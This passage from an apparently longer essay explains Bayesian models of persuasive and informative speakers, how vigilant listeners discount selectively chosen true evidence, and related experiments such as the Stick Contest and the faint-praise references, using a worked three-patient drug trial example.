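S(*u* | *w*) is the probability that the speaker says *u* when the true state is *w*. U is the utility of *u*, meaning how well it serves the speaker's purpose, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any utility into a positive weight. This is a soft maximisation, in which the speaker usually picks the best option but sometimes picks a worse one, and the worse an option is, the less often the speaker picks it. The number α sets how strongly the speaker favours better options. At α = 0 the speaker picks at random, and as α grows the speaker gets closer to always picking the best option.

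For an informative speaker, the utility is "epistemic", which means that it concerns knowledge:

U_epi(*u*; *w*) = ln L₀(*w* | *u*)

This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would give to the truth after hearing the statement. It is zero if the statement would make the listener certain of the truth, and more negative the less probable the truth would seem. A false statement would make the listener rule out the truth, so its utility is minus infinity and the speaker never makes it. Since exp(α × ln *x*) equals *x* to the power α, the speaker's weight for each statement is the literal listener's probability of the truth raised to the power α, as it was for the helpful sender in Ransom and colleagues' model.

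Suppose two of the three patients in a trial improved, and the speaker wants the listener to know whether most of them did. The literal listener gives the truth a probability of 13/16 after seeing either record of improvement, and 3/16 after seeing the record of the patient who did not improve. With α = 0, the speaker picks a record at random, and so shows an improved patient two times in three. That probability rises to 90% with α = 1, 97% with α = 2, and practically 100% with a very large α. The speaker with a very large α is the informative speaker of the original example, who always shows a record from the majority.

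Scontras and colleagues show how closely this formula follows Grice. They also subtract a term for the effort a statement takes, which does not matter here because all records are equally easy to show. The speaker's weights then split into three factors, each matching one of Grice's maxims: whether the statement is true (Quality), how few states it leaves open (Quantity) and how little effort it needs (Manner). The power α applies only to the second and third, so even a careless speaker in the model tells the truth.

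The model has no separate factor for the maxim of Relation, on which many palters depend. Relation enters through the choice of states, which determines the question the speaker is helping to answer. If the speaker in the three-patients example wanted the listener to know exactly *which* patients improved, all three records would be equally useful, because each rules out half of the probability. An informative speaker would then choose among them at random, and a listener who knew this would do no better than the literal listener. The credulous listener in the example does better because the speaker is answering a simpler question.

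Doctors want to know whether the drug works, which the speaker cannot tell for certain from three patients. Scontras and colleagues also give a version of the model for speakers who are unsure of the truth. Such a speaker prefers the statement that brings the listener's probabilities closest to the speaker's own, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This version leads to the same choices. A speaker who has seen two patients out of three improve gives the drug a 75% chance of being good. Showing an improved patient brings the literal listener to 75%, while showing the other patient would bring the listener to 25%.

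### The persuasive speaker

Barnett and colleagues add a second kind of utility, for speakers who want the listener to believe something in particular:

U_pers(*u*; *w\**) = ln L₀(*w\** | *u*)

The goal state *w\** is what the speaker wants the listener to believe, and it may or may not be the true state *w*. The formula is otherwise the same as before, so the persuasive speaker wants the literal listener to give a high probability to the goal instead of the truth. The speaker's total utility combines the two:

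U(*u*; *w*, *w\**) = U_epi(*u*; *w*) + β × U_pers(*u*; *w\**)

The number β is the weight of the agenda. At β = 0 the speaker is purely informative.

Suppose that only one of the three patients improved, and that the speaker wants the listener to believe that most did. The speaker can show the one success or one of the two failures. The success has an epistemic utility of ln(3/16), about −1.67, and a persuasive utility of ln(13/16), about −0.21. For a failure, the two values are swapped. If β = 0, only the epistemic values count, so the failure has the higher total utility (−0.21 versus −1.67). If β = 1, both records have a total of −1.88 and the speaker is indifferent. If β = 2, the success has the higher total (−2.09 versus −3.56). In this example, a speaker with a large α switches abruptly from informing to persuading once β, the weight on persuasion, exceeds 1.

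When most patients did improve, the persuasive speaker's two utilities favour the same record. The hostile sender whom Ransom and colleagues modelled with a negative α is different, because it tries to keep the receiver from the truth whatever the truth is, whereas a sponsor with a good drug is happy for doctors to learn that it works.

A purely persuasive speaker drops the epistemic term, but must still choose among true statements:

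S(*u* | *w*, *w\**) ∝ L₀(*w\** | *u*)^(αβ), for every *u* that is true in *w*

Barnett and colleagues reach the same formula without assuming that the speaker is indifferent to the truth. In their experiment, contestants argue about the average length of five sticks and each show one of them. The state is the complete set of sticks, so every stick they could show is equally informative about it, and the epistemic term cancels out. The web page *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, which shares the paper's title and restates its model in a form that a computer can check, writes the speaker's rule this way, with a factor that is 1 for sticks in the set and 0 for all others. Only the product of α and β matters in the formula, so a listener cannot tell from the choices alone whether a speaker who sometimes shows unfavourable evidence has a weak agenda or is careless in pursuing a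 strong one.

### The listener who reasons backwards

The listener in the third layer applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice:

L₁(*w* | *u*, *w\**, β) ∝ S(*u* | *w*, *w\**, β) × P(*w*)

L₁(*w* | *u*, *w\**, β) is the probability this listener assigns to *w* after hearing *u*, given what the listener believes about the speaker's goal, *w\**, and its weight, β. While the literal listener considered only whether *u* would be true in each state, this listener considers how likely the speaker would be to choose *u* in that state.

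Credulous and vigilant listeners both use this formula, but the credulous listener assumes that the speaker's β is zero, while the vigilant listener assumes that it is positive. In the simplest version of the three-patients example, α is very large and the vigilant listener is sure that the speaker wants only to persuade. Each listener then has a definite idea of what the speaker would show after each possible trial. The table gives probabilities in 64ths.

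| Patients improved | If the drug is good | If the drug is bad | Informative speaker shows | Persuasive speaker shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 1 | Improved | Improved |
| 2 | 27 | 9 | Improved | Improved |
| 1 | 9 | 27 | Not improved | Improved |
| 0 | 1 | 27 | Not improved | Not improved |

The listener calculates the probability of a report for each kind of drug by adding the probabilities of the rows in which the speaker would make that report. A persuasive speaker shows an improved patient whenever there is one, which has probability 63/64 if the drug is good and 37/64 if it is bad. If the prior odds are even, the vigilant listener then believes the drug is good with probability 63/(63 + 37), or 63%. A persuasive speaker shows a patient who did not improve only when nobody improved, which has probability 1/64 if the drug is good and 27/64 if it is bad. In that case, the vigilant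 listener's probability that the drug is good falls to 1/28, or about 4%.

| What the speaker shows | Credulous listener | Literal listener | Vigilant listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who improved | 84% | 75% | 63% |
| A patient who did not improve | 16% | 25% | 4% |

### Why bad news counts for more

Vigilance lowers the listener's estimate after either report, because informative and persuasive speakers differ only when exactly one patient improved, and this result is three times as common with a bad drug as with a good one (27/64 against 9/64). The credulous listener expects an informative speaker to report it as bad news, while the vigilant listener expects a persuasive speaker to report it as good news. After a report of improvement, the odds in favour of the good drug are therefore 54:10 for the credulous listener and 63:37 for the vigilant listener.

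A failure is worse news from a sponsor than from an informative speaker. An informative speaker shows a failure after any trial in which most patients failed, so the odds are 10:54. A sponsor shows a failure only when no patient improved. This again rules out the trials with one success, and the odds fall to 1:27.

Fang and colleagues attribute the vigilant listener's protection to this reasoning about alternatives. A vigilant listener who sees a favourable record realises that the speaker would have shown the same record even if only one patient had improved. If the record is unfavourable, the listener realises that the speaker would have shown something else if any patient had improved.

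The vigilant listener should also arrive at 63% if told only that at least one of the three patients improved. A persuasive speaker will show a success whenever there is one, so the listener learns only that there was at least one. In a larger trial, at least one success is likely anyway, so the listener learns little, as with the sponsor's announcement that "some patients improved". With ten patients, a vigilant listener who sees the record of one who improved should move only from 50% to about 51%.

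### What each listener gains and loses

A persuasive speaker cannot raise the vigilant listener's estimates on average. If half of all drugs are good, this speaker shows an improved patient in 78% of trials. The vigilant listener then puts the probability that the drug is good at 63% in those trials and 4% in the rest, which averages to 50%, the same as before the trial. The credulous listener's estimates are 84% and 16%, which average to 69%, so the speaker gains 19 percentage points from that listener's mistake.

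The figures below are the average probability each listener assigns, after one report, to the drug being good. They are shown separately for good and bad drugs to show how well each listener tells the two apart.

| Speaker | Listener | If the drug is good | If the drug is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Credulous | 74% | 26% |
| Informative | Vigilant | 54% | 13% |
| Persuasive | Credulous | 83% | 55% |
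| Persuasive | Vigilant | 62% | 38% |

Two of Fang and colleagues' findings already appear after this single report. The credulous listener learns fast from an informative speaker, with a gap of 47 points between good drugs and bad ones. But when a persuasive speaker reports on a bad drug, the credulous listener on average becomes more confident in it. The vigilant listener, hearing the persuasive speaker, moves in the right direction for both kinds of drug, but only half as far as the credulous listener does with an informative speaker. However careful the listener is, it cannot learn as much from the persuasive speaker, who shows the same thing whether one, two or three patients improved.

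Misplaced vigilance also misleads listeners. A listener who mistakes an informative speaker for a persuasive one believes, on average, that the drug has a 33% probability of being good, when half of all drugs are. This listener gives little weight to honest good news and treats honest bad news as though it meant that no patient had improved.

### Speakers with mixed or weak agendas

Real speakers are seldom purely persuasive and seldom choose perfectly. The following table shows how probable a vigilant listener who knows α and β should think it is that the drug is good, when the speaker has both kinds of utility and wants the listener to think most patients improved. In each pair, the first figure is the probability after a record of improvement, and the second is the probability after a record of no improvement.

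| Weight of the agenda (β) | α = 1 | α very large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81%, 19% | 84%, 16% |
| 1 | 75%, 15% | 75%, 13% |
| 2 | 68%, 10% | 63%, 4% |
| 4 | 63%, 4% | 63%, 4% |

The more a speaker wants to persuade, the more a listener should discount a favourable record, up to a limit. Once the speaker is certain to show a success whenever there is one, a stronger wish to persuade makes no difference, because no one can show an improved patient from a trial that had none. In this example, a vigilant listener who overestimates how much a speaker wants to persuade will therefore never go below 63% after good news. Carelessness has opposite effects at the top and bottom of the table. It makes an informative speaker's good news less convincing, because the speaker shows some of it by accident, and a persuasive speaker's good news more convincing, because such a speaker sometimes shows a failure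 even when there is a success to show.

### What the model assumes

The vigilant listener in the example knows which way the speaker's agenda points, and a mistake about this matters a lot. If the speaker works for a rival company and wants the drug to look bad, they will show an improved patient only if all three improved. The same favourable record should then raise the listener's probability to 27/28, or about 96%. A listener who mistook the rival for the sponsor would stop at 63%. Barnett and colleagues note that a listener who is unsure of β can start with a range of possible values and learn about the agenda and the world together from what the speaker says.

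An agenda also need not conflict with the listener's interests. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) models a speaker who recommends an action and values the result as

λ × the listener's benefit + (1 − λ) × the speaker's benefit

where λ runs from 0 for a completely selfish speaker to 1 for a completely altruistic one. If what benefits the speaker has no connection with what benefits the listener, a large reward for the speaker gives the listener a reason to discount the advice, since the speaker might have given it for the reward alone. The more benevolent the speaker, the weaker this reason is.

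The model also assumes that the persuasive speaker plans for a literal listener. The vigilant listener reasons about that plan, but the speaker does not anticipate this. The simplification is harmless in the three-patients example. A speaker who expected vigilance would still show an improved patient whenever possible, because doing so leaves the listener at 63% rather than 4%. The listener's reasoning therefore remains correct, and further rounds of reasoning about each other would change nothing.

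That can fail if speakers care about looking impartial. Barnett and colleagues sketch a more sophisticated speaker who is penalized for seeming biased, and suggest that this speaker might hold back the strongest evidence and show something milder. The speaker in the example has only two kinds of record, and so has no milder good news to show.

People may not reason much further than this. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) proposes a listener who can take at most two steps of such reasoning. The wording of the claim also limits the number of steps to one more than the number of attributions, such as "says" or "believes", nested inside it. "Some patients improved" contains no attributions, so even a listener capable of two steps would take only one.

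The most important assumption is that the speaker tells the truth. It is why the vigilant listener can learn anything from a purely persuasive speaker. If the speaker could forge records without risk, they would present an improved patient from every trial, and the listener would stay at 50%. Barnett and colleagues' equations also allow a slightly weaker assumption, in which the literal listener gives a false statement a tiny weight instead of zero. The statement's epistemic utility is then very low but finite, so a speaker with a large enough β would occasionally lie.

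### When speakers may lie

A liar can claim anything, but has to consider whether the listener will believe it. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, modeled this problem and tested the model with a game. A sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red, truthfully or not. The receiver knows the proportion of red marbles in the box but doesn't see the draw, and can accept the report or reject it as a lie.

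In one version, an accepted report earns the sender a point for every red marble reported and the receiver a point for every blue one. If the receiver rejects a lie, the receiver gains five points and the sender loses five. If the receiver rejects a true report, both score as if the receiver had accepted it, except that the receiver also loses five points. Oey and colleagues told players to win by as many points as possible. Rejecting a report of *r* red marbles is therefore the better choice when the probability that it is a lie exceeds 5/(5 + 2*r*). The threshold is 26% for a report of seven and 20% for a report of ten. Large claims are thus riskier for the sender because they are usually less plausible and the receiver needs less suspicion to challenge them.

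Here the receiver judges whether a report is true by combining how common the reported result is with how likely the sender is to invent it. In the three-patients example, the listener already knows that the record is true and has to judge only why the speaker picked it. The reasoning is also less stable when speakers can lie. If receivers challenge every large claim, senders do better with modest lies, but once senders tell modest lies, large claims deserve more trust and large lies succeed again. To stop this cycle, Oey and colleagues assume that each player expects a mixture of opponents, some who respond at random, some who think one step ahead, and others who think further. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for the probabilities of the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on.

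In their first experiment, 212 students each played 100 rounds against a computer they believed was another person. Each extra red marble in the true draw cut the odds of a lie by about a quarter when red marbles earned the sender points, and raised the odds by about 16% when blue marbles did. The students also adjusted the size of their lies to the share of red marbles in the box, which they would have had no reason to do if they were limiting their dishonesty only to protect their self-image. In a second experiment, senders fitted their lies to what the receiver believed about the box, even when they knew the receiver was wrong. A palterer is limited instead by the true statements available, and the receiver's beliefs about what is plausible don't make more of them available.

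## Discounting a claim by asking what else could have been said

A palterer can make only true statements, so a listener can learn from which one the palterer chooses. A trial sponsor that could truthfully say that most patients improved would be unlikely to say only that some did. A doctor who hears "some" therefore has reason to think that "most" would have been false.

Suppose the sponsor of the three-patient trial describes the results in words instead of showing a record. It knows all three results and can say that all, most or some of the patients improved. It always makes the strongest of these statements that is true. "Some" is literally true if one, two or three patients improved, but this sponsor says it only if exactly one did. The probability of exactly one improvement is 9/64 with a good drug and 27/64 with a bad one, so hearing "some" lowers the listener's probability that the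 drug is good from 50% to 25%.

| What the sponsor says | Probability that the drug is good, taking the words literally | The same, if the sponsor would have said anything stronger that was true |
|---|---|---|
| "All the patients improved" | 96% | 96% |
| "Most of the patients improved" | 84% | 75% |
| "Some of the patients improved" | 63% | 25% |

When the sponsor could show only one record, the vigilant listener's estimate never fell below 63% after good news, because the sponsor could not show that a second patient had improved. Here the sponsor could have said so. The difference grows with the size of the trial. With ten patients, a single record of improvement would leave the listener's estimate at about 51%, while "some" from a sponsor free to say "most" would leave it at about 8%.

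Grice's maxim of Quantity, which asks speakers to be as informative as the conversation requires, supports the same inference even when the listener trusts the speaker. But a speaker who is trying to be informative may leave out the exact share because it doesn't seem relevant, whereas a sponsor selling a drug always has a reason to mention a better result. The inference applies the unravelling argument, in which listeners treat silence as a sign of bad news, to weak statements.

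### Faint praise

Like the letter for Grice's philosophy candidate, a reference for a mathematics degree that says only that James is polite and punctual will probably hurt his chances, though both are good qualities. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, point out that this seems to conflict with Bayes' rule, under which positive information should only raise belief. They resolve the conflict by arguing that readers respond to what the letter omits as well as what it includes.

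Their earlier paper compares this to reading a railway timetable. If a timetable lists every stop and Oxford isn't on the list, the train does not stop at Oxford. A reference is a less complete list, so its gaps are weaker evidence. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, write *h* for the hypothesis that James is good at mathematics and *n* for the referee's saying nothing about it either way. The omission lowers the reader's belief in *h* when

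P(*n* | *h*) < P(*n* | not *h*)

which means that the referee is less likely to leave the subject out if James is good at it than if he is not.

Suppose a mathematics teacher leaves mathematical ability out of 10% of references for good mathematicians and 80% of references for weak ones. A reader who thought a pupil was 50% likely to be a good mathematician should lower that estimate to 1/9, or about 11%, if the teacher's reference doesn't mention ability. If the reference instead came from a personal tutor who hardly knows the pupils, and who leaves ability out of 90% of references for good mathematicians and all references for weak ones, the reader should lower the estimate only to about 47%.

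Harris and colleagues tested this with 95 students, who read James's university application and rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place to study mathematics. They then read that he was punctual and "always did his best to look smart". This lowered their ratings when it came from his mathematics teacher, but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. A third group read the teacher's strong praise of his mathematical ability first, and the remark about punctuality then raised their ratings. The reference no longer had a suspicious gap, so the remark counted as a small point in his favour.

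The students also estimated how likely the referee was to mention or omit James's ability. Of the 62 who read only the weak praise and gave estimates, four gave figures that did not satisfy the inequality, and none of the four marked James down. This is weak support, because four people is very few and nearly everyone who read the tutor's letter must have satisfied the inequality too, yet that group showed no reliable drop. The sizes of the estimates provide better support. When Harris and colleagues put each student's figures into Bayes' rule, the predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.43, and the model had no adjustable numbers to improve the fit.

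### When weak evidence backfires

Psychologists have found similar drops outside letters of reference. Brown University (2011) announced experiments by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman on what they called the weak evidence effect. In one question, reprinted in the post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, people read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, then estimated how likely it was that these would make up at least a fifth of American cars by 2025. Some also read that the Senate had passed a bill offering a $250 tax credit for hybrids. They gave lower estimates than those who had not, although others who judged the credit by itself thought it made the outcome more likely.

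A reader might reason that if $250 was the best support anyone could mention, there could not be much support for these cars. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman reported that their second experiment ruled out this explanation of the effect. They argued instead that the effect is a mistake people make because they concentrate on the one weak cause they have read about and forget the others, such as fuel prices.

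Both explanations may be right in different settings. As Barnett and colleagues observe, showing that weak evidence can backfire doesn't explain why it does. Their explanation predicts that weak evidence should backfire only for listeners who expect the speaker to present the strongest evidence available, which the forgetting explanation doesn't predict.

### Five sticks

The test of this prediction used sticks as evidence so that everyone could see how strong the evidence was. There are five sticks, each equally likely to be any length from 1 to 9 inches, and a judge has to decide whether they average more than 5 inches. A contestant who wants the judge to say "more" can see all five and shows the judge one that is 6 inches long. The question is what the judge should infer about the average from being shown that stick.

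For the average to be above 5, the five sticks must total more than 25 inches, so the other four must total more than 19. A literal listener assumes the 6-inch stick was chosen at random. The other four then have an expected total of 20, and the probability that they exceed 19 is about 58%, slightly higher than the 50% the listener started with.

A listener who is sure that the contestant chose the longest stick knows that the other four are each between 1 and 6 inches long. Their expected total is 14 inches, and their maximum is 24. For the total to exceed 19, the four sticks' combined shortfall from that maximum must be less than 5 inches, although each stick alone can fall short by anything from 0 to 5. The probability of this is 1/(4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 1/24, or about 4%.

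| Stick shown | Probability that the average is above 5, if the stick is random | The same, if it is the longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 58% | 4% |
| 7 inches | 66% | 29% |
| 8 inches | 73% | 59% |
| 9 inches | 80% | 80% |

A 7-inch stick is well above the midpoint, but it still counts against a contestant who shows it as the longest of five. The longest stick helps the contestant only if it is more than 7⅔ inches. At 9 inches the two listeners agree, because no stick could have been longer.

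### The Stick Contest

In Barnett and colleagues' Stick Contest, a judge decided whether the average length of five sticks was above or below 5 inches. One contestant stood to gain if the judge chose above, and the other if the judge chose below. Participants first saw sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show first. They then judged a new set, knowing that it had five sticks and what each contestant wanted. After seeing one stick that a contestant had chosen, they moved a slider to show which way they were leaning.

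Of 804 people recruited online, 723 passed the checks on attention and understanding, and 67% of those expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. Participants rated the contestant's claim on a scale where 50 is neutral and 100 is certainty that it is true. After seeing only weak evidence, a stick one inch on the favourable side of the midpoint, those who expected the strongest stick first gave an average answer of 34.7. The others, who expected contestants to hold something back, averaged 50.1. An earlier version of the experiment with 708 participants gave a similar result, with an average of 37.5 for those who expected the strongest stick first.

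Participants' explanations suggest that many were reasoning about alternatives. One wrote that "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there". People who expected weaker sticks often had a reason too, such as wanting to "show some variation to gain trust". The two groups did about equally well on further checks that their answers were consistent.

Neither group's answers quite matched the calculations. Participants who expected the strongest stick stayed far above 4%, but moderate doubt about the contestant's strategy would be enough to explain the difference. A judge who thought the contestant equally likely to show the longest stick or a random one should answer 35%. The other group's average of 50.1 is harder to explain. A judge who is sure that a 6-inch stick is the contestant's *second* longest should answer about 36%, because three of the remaining sticks must then be shorter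 than 6 inches. Anyone in this group who expected the second-longest stick should therefore have become doubtful too. The average looks more like people took the stick roughly at face value.

The study also measured participants' expectations without changing them. People who expect contestants to show their best stick may differ in other ways from those who don't, and all participants had thought about the contestants' choices just before acting as judge. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge both points and suggest training people on contestants who lead with stronger or weaker sticks, to test more directly whether expectations cause the effect.

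### A rival that ignores the speaker

Weak evidence can also lower belief in a model that contains no speaker at all. Craig McKenzie, Susanna Lee and Karen Chen proposed in 2002 that people compare a case with a minimum acceptable strength and count anything weaker as a point for the other side. In its simplest form,

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the evidence − minimum acceptable strength)

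Suppose a listener starts with a belief of 0.5, uses a weight of 0.5 and expects a strength of at least 0.3. Evidence with a strength of 0.1 changes the belief by 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.1, to 0.4.

Barnett and colleagues fitted several models to the judges' answers and compared them using WAIC, a score based on how well a model predicts the data, with a penalty for flexibility. Lower scores are better.

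| Model | WAIC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence compared with a neutral point | 57.7 | 9.9 |
| Evidence compared with a minimum acceptable strength | −13.3 | 9.6 |
| Listener reasons about the speaker; everyone treated alike | −13.3 | 9.5 |
| The same, but allowing for what each participant expected of contestants | −16.4 | 9.1 |

The last model has the best score, but it leads the minimum-strength model by 3.1 points, and each score has a standard error of about 9. Errors in scores on the same data tend to be positively correlated, so the lead may be more certain than those standard errors suggest, but the comparison gives no standard error for the difference. Without the information about what participants expected, the model of reasoning about the speaker did no better than a fixed threshold. No version of the threshold model used that information, although people who expect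 strong evidence might plausibly set a higher threshold.

The best-fitting model also lowers every predicted answer by about 11 points, whatever the participant expected, to match how people used the slider. So even in this model, part of the drop below 50 is unrelated to the speaker. The evidence for social reasoning is the 15-point difference between people with different expectations, which a threshold alone does not predict.

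The two accounts are more similar than their formulas suggest. Harris and colleagues report that McKenzie, Lee and Chen found that people demanded more than neutral evidence because the cases came from someone with a bias. They described a listener who thinks, "If that's the best they can do", and sides with the opponent. Harris and colleagues prefer to derive this reaction from Bayes' rule, which explains it without a separate threshold. Barnett and colleagues accept that a threshold model could use the same social reasoning to set the threshold. The question would then be how people carry out the inference, which the Stick Contest was not designed to test.

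### What the speaker knew and could have said

A weak statement suggests that no stronger one was true only if the speaker would have known of a stronger one. Suppose the sponsor's press officer has seen the record of just one of the three patients, picked at random, and that patient improved. "Some of the patients improved" is then the strongest thing the officer can say. Hearing it from this officer should raise the listener's probability that the drug is good to 75%, whereas hearing it from someone who had seen all three records should lower it to 25%. A listener who starts out thinking the speaker is equally likely to have seen one record or all three should end at 57%. A palterer can therefore weaken the inference by claiming not to know more.

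Even a lawyer who knows the facts and has a good case may overlook its best argument. A commenter on a blog post by Yudkowsky asks how a listener could tell this lawyer from one who has no good argument. The inference is safest when the speaker is both well informed and good at making their case. So the same dull remark can harm James more if it comes from his mathematics teacher than from his tutor.

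Listeners also need to know how strong the evidence could have been. Everyone in the Stick Contest knew that no stick was longer than 9 inches, but few doctors reading about an unfamiliar disease would know whether a 10% fall in deaths is disappointing or the best any drug has achieved. A listener who expects stronger evidence than anyone could have had will wrongly take an honest report as a sign that the speaker's case is weak.

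A speaker may also have a reason to hold back the best evidence, as some participants in the Stick Contest expected. When Barnett and colleagues added a listener who allows for speakers trying to look unbiased, the WAIC improved from −16.4 to −18.3, again a small change compared with the standard errors. A second measure of predictive accuracy did not improve.

### The rule behind the report

These complications all concern the rule by which the speaker decides what to say. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, argues that a listener should allow for this rule, as a contestant should in the Monty Hall problem. In the essay's main example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with equal probability. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says that the probability that the coin favours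 heads "could be almost anything", depending on how the speaker chose those flips. Three possible rules show how much it can vary:

- If the speaker decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they were, each head doubles the odds. The odds are 8:1 and the probability is 89%.
- If the speaker reports three heads whenever there are at least three, the listener learns only that there were at least three. This is nearly certain with one coin and has a probability of 70% with the other, so the answer is 59%.
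- If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails. The odds are 1:16 and the probability is 6%.

The third speaker's report, like faint praise, consists entirely of favourable facts and is strong evidence against what they seem to support.

In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief should rise with each new point a persuasive speaker makes, because the speaker might have had nothing more to say, and should fall when the speaker stops. Suppose the sponsor of the three-patient trial names patients who improved, one at a time, and will name them all. The listener's probability that the drug is good rises from 50% to 63% after the first name and to 84% after the second. If the sponsor stops there, it falls to 75%. If the sponsor had stopped after the first name, it would have fallen to 25%. Another commenter adds that the listener can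 get bad news before the speaker stops. People usually lead with their best arguments, so a weak opening suggests that the rest will be no better.

### When reasons seem unnecessary

A speaker who goes on arguing can arouse suspicion for a different reason. *The lady doth protest too much!* (Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which giving reasons takes effort, so speakers do it mainly when they expect disagreement. Suppose Anna tells Ben that she has ordered a takeaway, and gives four reasons for it even though he has no objection. He may infer that she expected him to disapprove, and wonder whether he has missed some drawback. In the model, he judges her reasons partly from his own original opinion and partly from the lower opinion she seemed to expect. If he gives the lower opinion enough weight, he can end up thinking worse of the order than if she had only mentioned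 it.

The relevant alternative here is giving no reasons. Weak evidence backfires because the speaker seems to have had nothing better. Giving many reasons might backfire in a similar way, because the speaker seems to have thought they were necessary. Pulapura and colleagues made each set of reasons strong and consistent, so that any backfire would not be due to weak reasons.

In an experiment, 60 people read text message exchanges, some about everyday actions and others about bigger decisions, such as moving to a new flat. The sender gave either four reasons or none. Participants rated how favourably the sender had expected the other person to feel about the action, and how favourably that person would feel now. Giving reasons lowered the first rating for everyday actions, as the model predicts, but not for bigger decisions, where some justification is normal.

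The reasons never credibly lowered the second rating. They left it about the same for everyday actions and raised it for bigger decisions. People seem to have noticed that the sender was being defensive, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the reasons. Pulapura and colleagues suggest that a message with no reasons may itself have seemed too brief, and that the best number of reasons might be between zero and four.

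The design also allows another explanation for the difference between everyday actions and bigger decisions. In the conversations about bigger decisions, the other person had hinted at wanting reasons, while the reasons for everyday actions were given unprompted. Reasons may have seemed defensive because nobody had asked for them, regardless of how much was at stake.

### Why nobody can follow the rule exactly

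The calculations with sticks and coins are manageable because the speaker has only a few things to say. Yudkowsky's advice becomes much harder to follow when a speaker could say anything. Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, uses mathematical logic to argue that it can be impossible. Imagine a listener who meets four conditions:

- a computer could calculate the listener's probabilities;
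- the probabilities of a claim and its denial never add up to more than 100%;
- the listener is certain that the speaker tells the truth;
- the listener gives at least a small probability to every sequence of statements that a computer program could produce.

Each condition looks reasonable, but no listener can meet all four. Suppose the speaker starts listing the theorems of arithmetic, as a program could do. After hearing enough of them, the listener will be more than 50% confident that the speaker is following this program and will eventually state every theorem. Since the speaker is truthful, the listener must give every theorem a probability above 50%, including those the speaker hasn't reached, and every claim that arithmetic disproves a probability below 50%. Anyone could then calculate the listener's probability for any arithmetic statement and get an answer that is always right if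 the statement is provable or disprovable. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for every statement, so no such listener can exist.

The listener's hypotheses include the speaker's correct rule, but no computer can work out everything that follows from it. This rules out a completely general method. In the Stick Contest and the three-patient trial, anyone can still list the possible reports and add up the cases, and the literal listener still gets the wrong answer. In open-ended conversation, a listener has to consider a limited set of things the speaker might have said and reasons for saying them, and may leave out the ones that matter.

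Yudkowsky warns against using that limit as a reason to disregard selected evidence altogether, because people can dismiss any unwelcome argument as "filtered". Someone who dislikes an argument has often followed the dispute for years and already knows the best points on their own side. If they hear another selected point from their opponents, they have no reason to suppose that there are further points against it, so it still counts. Yudkowsky recommends much more caution to someone hearing about a subject for the first time, and from one side only.

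## How fast listeners learn, and whether they learn the truth

People who hear only one side of a subject often hear many selected points about it. For example, a sponsor may announce trial results every few months for years. Later reports can correct a listener's false first impression, but they can also strengthen it if the listener misunderstands how the speaker chooses what to report.

In the three-patients example, suppose the speaker reports on the same drug round after round. The rounds are independent, so after each report the listener multiplies the odds by another likelihood ratio.

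### Adding up the evidence

Many reports are easier to follow with log-odds, because each report adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds instead of multiplying the odds by that ratio. The log-odds of a hypothesis are the natural logarithm of its odds. They are 0 when the odds are even, 2.94 at a probability of 95% (odds of 19:1) and −2.94 at a probability of 5%. For the credulous listener, a record of improvement adds ln(27/5), or 1.69, to the log-odds that the drug is good, and a record of no improvement subtracts 1.69. If the vigilant listener is again certain that the speaker wants only to persuade, a record of improvement adds just 0.53 and a record of no improvement subtracts 3.30.

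In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper from the Second World War, Turing (2015) scores evidence in the same way. His unit is the deciban, and each deciban multiplies the odds by the tenth root of 10, or about 1.26. In one example, the question is whether a man died of heart failure. If a ground-floor bedroom is ten times as common among people who die of heart failure as among others, learning that he had one adds 10 decibans. His father's death from heart failure adds 3.8, and the man's own death in bed brings the total to 18.1. A listener who starts from even odds needs 12.8 decibans to reach 95%.

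The speed of learning depends on how much each kind of report adds and how often it appears:

average change = P(improved) × ln [Q(improved | good) / Q(improved | bad)] + P(not improved) × ln [Q(not improved | good) / Q(not improved | bad)]

P is how often the speaker shows each kind of record, and Q is how often the listener expects to see it. An informative speaker with a good drug shows an improvement in 27 of 32 reports, so the credulous listener's log-odds rise by an average of 27/32 × 1.69 − 5/32 × 1.69 = 1.16 per report. Over many reports, chance variation matters less and the listener approaches certainty.

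This average is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a set of expected frequencies Q fits the actual frequencies P:

D(P‖Q) = the sum, over all possible reports, of P(report) × ln [P(report) / Q(report)]

The divergence is zero if Q matches P exactly and positive otherwise. Written this way, the average change in the log-odds of a good drug is

D(P‖Q if the drug is bad) − D(P‖Q if the drug is good)

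If the drug is good and the listener understands the speaker, the second term is zero and the first is positive, so on average the listener moves towards the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* calls this average the "expected quality of information" and proves that it is never negative when calculated from the true hypothesis. The average is zero only if every outcome has the same probability under both hypotheses.

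### Learning with the wrong model of the speaker

That guarantee disappears if the listener is wrong about how the speaker chooses what to disclose. A listener can make this mistake even while applying Bayes' rule perfectly. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) considers a receiver who shows selection neglect by averaging the values that advocates choose to show. A Bayesian would do the same if they falsely believed that the choice of what to show was unrelated to the values and to the truth.

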